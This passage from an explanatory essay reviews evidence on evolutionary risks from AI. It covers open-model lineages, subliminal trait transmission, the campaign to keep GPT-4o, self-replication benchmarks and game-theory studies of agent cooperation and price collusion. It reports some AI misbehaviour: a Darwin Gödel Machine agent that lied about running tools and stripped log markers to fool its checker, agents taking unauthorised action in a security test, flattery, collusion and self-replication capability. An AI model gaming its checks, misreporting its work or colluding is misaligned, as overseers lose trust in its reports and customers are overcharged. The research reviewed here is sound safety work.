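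They mainly recommend that people keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. The demand for absolute control follows from their argument, since imperfect control selects for systems that escape it. But it is the least realistic part of the plan, because anyone with a copy of a public model can make more. It would be easier to prevent self-copying systems from getting loose than to remove them afterwards.

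### Boudry's answer

Boudry replied in May 2026 that this danger is further off than the three researchers suggest. One of their main examples of a system approaching the ecosystem scenario is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a software agent's code and tests the new version. Successful versions join an archive and can be used to produce further ones. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which measure skill at fixing bugs and solving coding problems, so the agents don't decide what counts as success even though they change themselves.

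He also denies that selection for intelligence makes a system harder to control. Chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay grandmasters, but they are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, since a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write software and rent computers has many more ways to escape control, whether or not it would try.

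Boudry is more persuasive about the large number of people who modify AI models. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals without any central plan, and their different tastes produced very different breeds. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. It probably does, but having so many groups modify models also makes it more likely that a system will escape. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting a self-copying system loose, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be about 63%.

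Boudry compares platforms and criminals who select harmful traits to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. In both cases, the harm comes from people pursuing their own ends. This matters for policy because a government can fine the companies responsible, which it couldn't do if natural selection were the cause.

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, and he agrees that they would be hard to eradicate. But he predicts a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s without bringing down the internet, and he thinks tame AI systems would help hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

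Both precedents are less reassuring than they sound. By Boudry and Friederich's own account, most computer viruses don't mutate, so we can learn little about software that evolves from decades of living with them. Parasites need their hosts, but a feral AI would need people only while people ran the power stations and repaired the computers. In a footnote, Boudry acknowledges the worse precedent of human hunters driving several large animal species to extinction. He replies that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI systems would face tame ones of similar ability.

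The argument continued in PNAS that summer. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without permission. They said the ability to make such copies could start evolution, although these copies were not a product of it.

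They added that developers can only test how a complex AI system behaves, and that tests miss rare failures. For example, if an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If its copies perform a million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour alone. But a missed flaw in one puppy endangered a few people, whereas a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

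Boudry's objection to the precautionary principle is stronger. Refusing a technology has downsides too, and he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. He accepts that the principle makes more sense when a risk is catastrophic and irreversible. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most concrete proposal.

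### Who controls reproduction

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the Quillette magazine version of his May essay, Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues could accept this, and so could Hendrycks. They disagree about how much control people have now and whether they will keep it.

People can lose some control over an AI system long before it escapes onto the internet. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that AI systems, unlike earlier technologies, can influence their own reproduction. If a chatbot persuades a lonely user not to cancel a subscription, the user still makes the decision, but the chatbot has influenced it in a way that a dog bred by people could not. A company can also keep the legal right to remove a system but lose control in practice, for instance if it depends on the system so heavily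 that removing it would do too much damage.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check for this directly by asking whether each system could "become a lineage". Regulators would look at whether the system can create new copies without permission, whether changes to its code or memory persist, how new variants arise, what favors some variants over others, and whether it has access to resources such as cloud computers. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry and run shutdown tests they had specified in advance. Being able to create new systems doesn't give developers control if they can't stop existing ones from copying themselves.

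## Evidence on who decides which AI systems are copied

Hendrycks and his critics agree that, for now, people do most of the copying of AI systems. They disagree about how freely people choose what to copy and how long they will keep that choice. Since 2025, researchers have traced how open models descend from one another and tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. In the same period, OpenAI has twice removed a chatbot that some of its users loved.

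### Family trees of open models

Hugging Face is the largest public collection of AI models. Anyone can download a model there, adapt it and upload the result, and many people record which model they started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts from a version of IBM's Granite model and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. Some other lineages span nearly 40 generations.

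Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, the labels that give its licence, languages, task and so on, as a stand-in for DNA. They did not compare how the models behave. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did, so later models resemble earlier ones. But two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would not produce this pattern. If each child had a 15% chance of a random change in a given label, 85% of children would match their parent, but both siblings would have kept the label in only 72% of pairs. If instead 60% of children had the same change, 40% would match their parent and 52% of sibling pairs would match each other. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and mostly go in particular directions.

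The clearest evidence comes from licences. In 320,065 cases of one model descending from another, the licence changed 15% of the time. Laufer and colleagues found an order of the 20 most common licences in which 84% of the changes run in the same direction. If changes were equally common in both directions, no order could fit much more than half of them. Models mostly move from restrictive company licences to ones that allow almost any use. Descendants also lose languages other than English, and a child's documentation is about half as long as its parent's.

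All of these are changes between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Laufer and colleagues did not measure whether a permissive licence gives a model more descendants, so their study is good evidence of inheritance and directed variation, but not of selection. It gives moderate support to Boudry and Friederich, who expect developers to shape new variants deliberately. That support would be stronger if the labels recorded traits such as honesty. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the labels automatically.

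People do the breeding on Hugging Face, but the company that released the first model has little say in it. The licences there support the objection by Müller and colleagues that nobody is in overall charge. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the original terms, yet many descendants carry a different licence without those terms. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, also found that people can cheaply undo the training that makes a downloadable model refuse harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the original developer can't repair such weaknesses afterwards because it no longer hosts the model.

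### Traits that pass through training data

Breeders can't remove a trait they don't notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one language model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is sometimes much more likely to say cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

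This could strengthen Hendrycks's argument. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones. If faults spread the same way a preference for cats does, a developer could read every line of the training data and still unknowingly pass on a fault.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They worked mainly with two small open models and a training method called LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. Transmission was usually strongest with a medium-sized add-on, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training. Without those instructions,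 it mentioned wolves in 13% of its answers, not far above the 9% baseline.

Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence for Hendrycks's argument. It shows that hidden inheritance is possible, but a trait that vanishes when the opening instructions change is unlikely to last many generations. This conclusion may not hold for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues also found the effect. They trained both models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can say whether the effect is equally fragile there.

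### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI was trying to select for quality but was selecting for flattery, which was the same mistake Muir made with his hens.

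Hendrycks was right about the direction of the pressure in this case, and Boudry and Friederich were right that developers correct bad traits when they notice them. The correction was quick partly because the flattery was obvious. Users might never have complained about a version that flattered them half as much, and they might still have rated it well.

GPT-4o later provided a rough test of another of Hendrycks's predictions, that an AI system can survive by making its users fond of it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's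 warmth and conversational style.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, about six months after restoring it, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates how attached people were, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, so the great majority had still switched to other models.

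Some users were determined to keep GPT-4o. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the model's retirement a "calculated breach of trust". GPT-4o Restoration, a website that supports the campaign, sorted users' posts by the reasons they gave for keeping the model. The most common reason, in 36% of posts, was a trusted relationship with it. In 18%, users said that its replacements were no substitute. These figures cover only people who cared enough to post, so they can't show how common such attachment is.

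AISI's figures are better for that purpose. In its survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. AISI also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, people posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety or disturbed sleep. This is evidence that a minority of users are strongly attached, which could be enough to influence a company if those users pay.

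The campaign has continued. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that users had flooded an online question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to bring GPT-4o back. One campaigner had proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it retires, so that people could run them without the company. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available to software developers after February, but it planned to switch off the oldest version on October 23. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the developer service altogether on January 14, 2027.

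Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about another half a year, but OpenAI still retired it. OpenAI kept the power to decide and uses it routinely. On its *Deprecations* page, which lists coming retirements, it promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, or less if safety requires it. This is strong evidence for Boudry and Friederich's claim that companies still control the reproduction of their own closed models. But GPT-4o was an easy test of that control, because OpenAI had a replacement ready and almost everyone was already using it. A model that most customers depended on would be much harder to retire.

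GPT-4o was replaced, but some of its manner passed to its successors. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust how warm the chatbot is. These models reached far more people than GPT-4o did by then. On Hendrycks's "information's eye view", that is a success for the trait, and it moderately supports his claim that users' affection influences which traits spread. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier because customers ask for it is serving them, unless the friendliness also brings back flattery or makes lonely people more dependent.

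OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because nobody else had a copy. If the weights were made public, as proposed, a few devoted users could keep the model running and adapt it for as long as they liked, and neither OpenAI nor a regulator could easily withdraw it.

### Evolution as an engineering method

Some engineers use variation and selection on purpose. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Language models suggest changes, and the programs that score well become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 1%. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the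 intelligence explosion* mentions Google DeepMind's statement that a model had made its own training more efficient and OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to build itself.

A 1% saving is small, and the system had no role in deciding whether Google used it. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring rule and decided what to do with the best-scoring results, so this is a tightly controlled form of breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

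The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the case that worries Müller and colleagues, because its agents rewrite their own code. Over 80 rounds, the agents' success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from the code around it. Boudry is right that people set the tests here too.

But one of the experiments shows that this can guarantee very little. Agents sometimes claimed to have run a software tool when they hadn't. The researchers tried to breed out these false claims by scoring agents with a program that looked for certain markers in their logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change in the agent's ancestry. The case supports Boudry and Friederich on who sets the criteria,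 and Hendrycks on the effects of selecting by a criterion that is slightly wrong. A company that breeds thousands of agents and checks only their scores would probably miss such tricks.

AI systems also increasingly help produce ordinary models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. People still directed the development of new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a test in which AI systems rerun the analysis behind published papers. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

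In evolutionary terms, AI systems are producing more and more of the variation while people still do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more, so this change doesn't undermine their argument. It would be much weaker if companies also let AI systems judge which new models to keep. Companies might well be tempted to, since people can't review eight times as much code as carefully as before.

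### Copying without people

AI systems would go feral only if they could copy themselves without anyone's help. AISI built 86 tasks to measure the skills this would take, from getting money and computing power to keeping a copy running. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on these tasks in *RepliBench* (2025). They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of copying themselves, but could do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

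In AISI's later figures, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 groups of these self-replication tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage undetected. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

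These results favoured Boudry at the end of 2025, but they are now old. AISI announced no new replication scores on its blog between January and late October 2026. It did disclose that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in 2026. The agents were not copying themselves, but the incident makes it harder to rely on the absence of unprompted attempts at self-replication among older models.

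In a more recent paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests, as could stronger models. Smaller models, of the kind that might run on cheap household devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026.

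Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers simplified the experiments by removing some of the security that a real system would have. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a more basic objection, that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. This is a fair point about what the experiments showed, since a program that relies on a model in one place can be stopped there. It is less reassuring about the future, because Zhou and Freeman's warning is about small models that could run on the devices themselves.

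They expect such a population to grow slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a million in two months. Defenders who removed half the copies every three days would hold the number steady. The outcome would therefore depend on how fast people noticed and responded, which is closer to the lasting arms race Boudry describes than to a sudden takeover. But the defenders would have to act on devices owned by millions of people, many of whom never update them.

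The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It compares two studies from 2025. One used a few realistic scenarios and found weak evidence that models could replicate, while Black and colleagues tested many separate skills and found weak evidence against this. Neither study showed a model that kept copying itself past realistic obstacles. That is a reasonable judgement of the 2025 evidence, but Zhou and Freeman's result shifts the balance of evidence towards Müller and colleagues. The evidence that people control reproduction today is still stronger than the evidence that they are about to lose that control. The evidence of human control is weakest for open models, because no company can recall them.

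Even a program that copied itself freely would evolve only if its copies made lasting changes to themselves, such as rewriting their instructions or keeping notes on which tricks had worked, and passed those changes on. The Darwin Gödel Machine has shown that agents can improve through inherited changes to their code while the underlying model stays the same. No published experiment has yet combined this kind of improvement with copying outside human control.

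## Evidence on how AI agents treat one another and people

Hendrycks predicted that AI agents would trade favours, free ride, favour their own kind and work together in ways that harm people. Researchers have since tested language models in games with the same incentives. Most of them described a game to a ready-made model and recorded its moves. This shows how current models behave, but not how natural selection would change them. A few newer experiments add selection by copying the agents that earn the most.

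### Returning favours

In October 2026, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* compared older models with three that reason before they answer (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2). The reasoning models behaved more alike, and their partner's actions influenced them far more than the emotion the partner showed. Unlike the older models, they also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does.

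Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found much bigger differences among 25 models of all sizes. In games such as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because GPT-5 Nano played against other models while Opus 4.6 played only scripted opponents. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more with more cooperative opponents. But the gap remains on moves after an opponent cooperated, when Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%. After a defection, Opus 4.6 cooperated less than 5% of the time, so its strategy was close to tit-for-tat.

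The players knew that round ten was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so a partner would have learned little from the first nine rounds about what it would do in the tenth. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative. Cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of Google's Flash models, but fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) in OpenAI's small models. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. That figure is mistaken, because defection less than doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%, as cooperation fell from 50.3% to 6.3%. Model size may explain part of the drop in OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4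 cooperated 48% of the time.

Agents need memory to reciprocate, but more memory doesn't always increase cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always contributed to a public good when it had no record of earlier rounds, but only about 70% of the time when it had a record of the last 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 contributed every time in both cases.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of two models and ten strategies, and high scorers got more copies after each phase. With the usual tournament payoffs, cooperating with a grudger, which never cooperates again after a defection, scores at least as well as defecting only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. When that chance was 90%, Gemini 2.5 Flash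 cooperated in 85% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 88%. When it was 25%, Gemini's rate fell to 2% and GPT-4o mini's rose to 96%. In that tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated.

This fits Hendrycks's warning that competition can eliminate the kinder agent. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, and selection changed only the number of copies of each agent. Gemini was ruthless from the start because its prompt included the probability that the game would end.

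### Free riding

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether models contribute to a shared pool because it benefits them or simply by default. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they each put 0, 2 or 4 into the pool. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk. Splitting the target therefore leaves players better off on average only if *p* is above one half.

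Huynh and colleagues first had six copies of one model play together. These are the average amounts each player paid in, with the usual prompt and with one stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered:

| | No risk, usual prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
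| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, four of the five models paid in even when there was no risk, which helped nobody. Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly stopped two of them from doing so, but those two still paid a full share at a 10% risk. Extreme caution could explain paying at 10% but not at zero. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified which choice paid more, but they kept contributing the same amounts. The models' cooperation looks more like habit than kindness or calculation, so it is weak evidence about how they would behave with real money at stake.

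Some apparent free riding was also just bad play that a selfish agent who understood the game would have avoided. When Qwen3-235B played with five scripted players who always paid 2, it usually paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, which left the pool at 118, just short of the target. At a 90% risk, this saved it 2 units but cut the amount it could expect to keep from 20 to 2.2.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether AI agents cooperate when they have nothing to gain from free riding. Ten copies of a model each held different information that the others needed for their tasks. The agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers instructed them to maximise the group's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the tasks possible with perfect cooperation, while OpenAI's o3 completed 17%.

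To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 completed 95% of the tasks when software answered every request, so it could do them. It completed only 15% when software made the requests and o3 just had to answer them. They conclude that o3 withheld information. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests and completed 50% of the tasks, but it completed only 17% when the requests were automatic. Something about the automatic requests may have made it less likely to answer.

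A purely selfish agent would have no reason either to share or to withhold in this game, so withholding looks more like treating colleagues as rivals. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that had withheld the most.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. If all seven joined the same pool, a player got back 0.23 of each token it contributed. Free riders, who gave a quarter of their tokens or less, made up 69% of cases for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, both reasoning models. Four models without built-in reasoning had no free riders. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast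 between o1 and GPT-4o, and found that adding o1 to a mixed group lowered cooperation in the whole group.

But o3-mini, another reasoning model, had no free riders at its medium setting and 30% at its high setting. Affonso also found that a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's reasoning ability. The earlier finding is fairly solid for the o1 models but doubtful as a general rule.

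Too little foresight can be just as harmful. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, few models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of taking too much. A newer version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), let five agents propose and vote on their own fishing rules. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when there weren't enough fish to feed everyone.

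### Copying the agents that earn most

The most direct test of Hendrycks's evolutionary argument is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. Each round, every agent got the same five-digit arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. The agents never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were right.

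One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. The other market charged agents one unit for each token (a piece of a word) they wrote and did not fine mistakes. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the starting average, lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer, and one of the surviving prompts began "You are a silent calculator". Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10% because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right.

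Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could have been due to chance. The rewriting may therefore tend to produce careful prompts even without selection, which makes the rise in the first market less striking and the collapse in the second more striking.

This is good evidence that selection can spread a harmful trait without any agent wanting it, but weaker evidence that markets will do so, because the customers in this market never checked an answer. Their behavior matches the case in the earlier small model of ruthless agents where owners trace none of the damage. The agents' underlying model never changed, and nothing suggests that the surviving agents cared about surviving.

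In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of AI assistant. Three models, instructed to be either selfish or public-spirited, wrote strategies for three games as code. Users tended to switch to whatever had earned others more. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended at 65% in a public goods game and 91% in a game with a shared resource. Groups of 64 ended at 4% and 15%, with selfish instructions dominant in both games.

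The payoffs partly explain this, since a player who gives 1 unit to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The simulation also assumes that users can see what others earn and don't mind switching. Still, it supports Hendrycks's inequality better than his prediction of selfish AI. The assistants did what their users asked, and together the users produced a result that was bad for nearly all of them. Willis and colleagues point to a real case in which AI crawlers competing for training data sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

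Which agents selection favours also depends on whom they compete with. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of their five models would spread if players copied higher earners. Within one group, players who pay less always end up with more than the others, even if the whole group fails. In a population of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, playing in random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risks favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its share. A population of seven or eight was enough to cause this change, so a designer could sometimes avoid selecting harmful behaviour by comparing agents across several groups.

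Huynh and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved. Selection among individuals led to defection, while selection among groups kept the prompts cooperative, as Nowak's theory would suggest. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation lasted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents, but its stability depended heavily on the network of interactions between them.

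*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) shows that outcomes can depend heavily on starting conditions. In the experiment, 12 agents played a game in which one agent gives and the other receives double the amount. Partners never met twice, so cooperation had to rest on reputation. The richer half survived each of ten generations, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

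Donations fell over the generations in all five GPT-4o runs and changed little on average in the Gemini 1.5 Flash runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like a threshold in initial generosity, though five runs are too few to be sure. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version without selection, so Claude may simply write more generous strategies when asked to revise old ones.

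### Favouring their own kind

Hendrycks expected AI systems to favour their copies and variants because of kin selection. None of these experiments had a model divide resources between its copies and people, but there is some evidence of related biases. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Papachristou and Yuan that language models forming networks prefer links to models like themselves.

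*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested models that screen job applicants, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. The models tended to prefer their own versions of the résumés to equally good versions by people or other models. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which PNAS published in 2025, found that models choosing between descriptions of products or scientific papers mostly favoured text by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over text by people.

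This preference could help a model spread, though it is not nepotism in the usual sense. The model may simply favor a familiar style, and the winner is a person who used a chatbot, not another AI system. Suppose a screening model picks a résumé in its own style over an equally good human-written one 60% of the time. Using the model then raises an applicant's chance from 40% to 50% against a rival who also uses it, and from 50% to 60% against a rival who writes by hand. Each applicant therefore does better by using the employer's model, but once they all do, only its maker has gained. People who can't or won't use it are worse off. The preference would be selfish by the textbook's definition.

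Earlier experiments had found that agents also favour others who share an arbitrary group label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents into two such groups and had them hand out points for ten rounds. Agents didn't leave on their own to join a richer group, even when moving was free, but many of the weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. This fits the earlier point that group loyalty need not divide AIs from humans. Researchers have also begun to test whether models will protect other models from being shut down, which would be closer to the united front that Hendrycks fears.

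### Price collusion

Lee had four AI agents run competing firms for 200 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. If every firm chose its most profitable price given the others' prices, the price would be 1.33. If all four acted as a monopolist, it would be 2.05, or 54% more. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each makes 0.20 a round at the monopoly price, but a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 makes 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each.

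Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for four copies of a DeepSeek model. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Real competitors may use different models, so Lee also tested markets that mixed them. Collusion fell significantly below the average for single-model markets only when all four firms used different models. Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and the other models profited by pricing a few cents below it. DeepSeek's firms earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude's, Gemini's and GPT's. A regulator who punished only the firm that raised prices first would miss firms that gained more from the increase.

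*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a reason why differences between agents can sometimes help customers. An agent that cares less about future profits has more to gain from undercutting now, which makes high prices harder to sustain. The paper also notes that companies started using language models to set prices so recently that there is little public data, so these results come from simulated markets. Lee's agents were the cheapest models available, with reasoning set to a minimum, and stronger models may behave differently.

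More than one laboratory has found the basic result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues on whether language models would keep prices high without anyone designing them to collude. Lee reports that GPT-4 agents quickly did so, and that seemingly harmless changes to the prompt altered how much they colluded. A company could therefore unknowingly raise its prices by rewording an instruction.

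The agents in these pricing experiments kept prices high because that served the owners who had told them to make money, and selection played no part. An agent that serves its owner can therefore harm people outside the deal. Affonso cites a similar finding by Köbis and others, in which AI agents complied with 79% to 98% of requests to be dishonest, compared with 42% for human agents.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most collusive model in Lee's markets and one of the most reliable contributors in Huynh and colleagues' game, where its groups reached the target 98% of the time. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a willingness to hold back while others do the same would help the agents in both. This restraint protects everyone in a game about a shared disaster, but in a market it lets sellers overcharge customers. Training models to be more cooperative in general could therefore make some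 problems worse, a concern that Hendrycks and the cooperative AI researchers share.

Forbidding collusion may not be enough to prevent it. Lee describes a 2026 experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and others placed pairs of agents in a simulated market. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external system that enforced the rule did.

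## Evidence on whether AI developers and states can stop racing

A company that knew its rivals were holding back would race anyway in a prisoner's dilemma, but would hold back too in a stag hunt. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for a few weeks, and the United States and China started to discuss common limits, so there is now some evidence to compare with these models.

### The textbook's examples, a few years later

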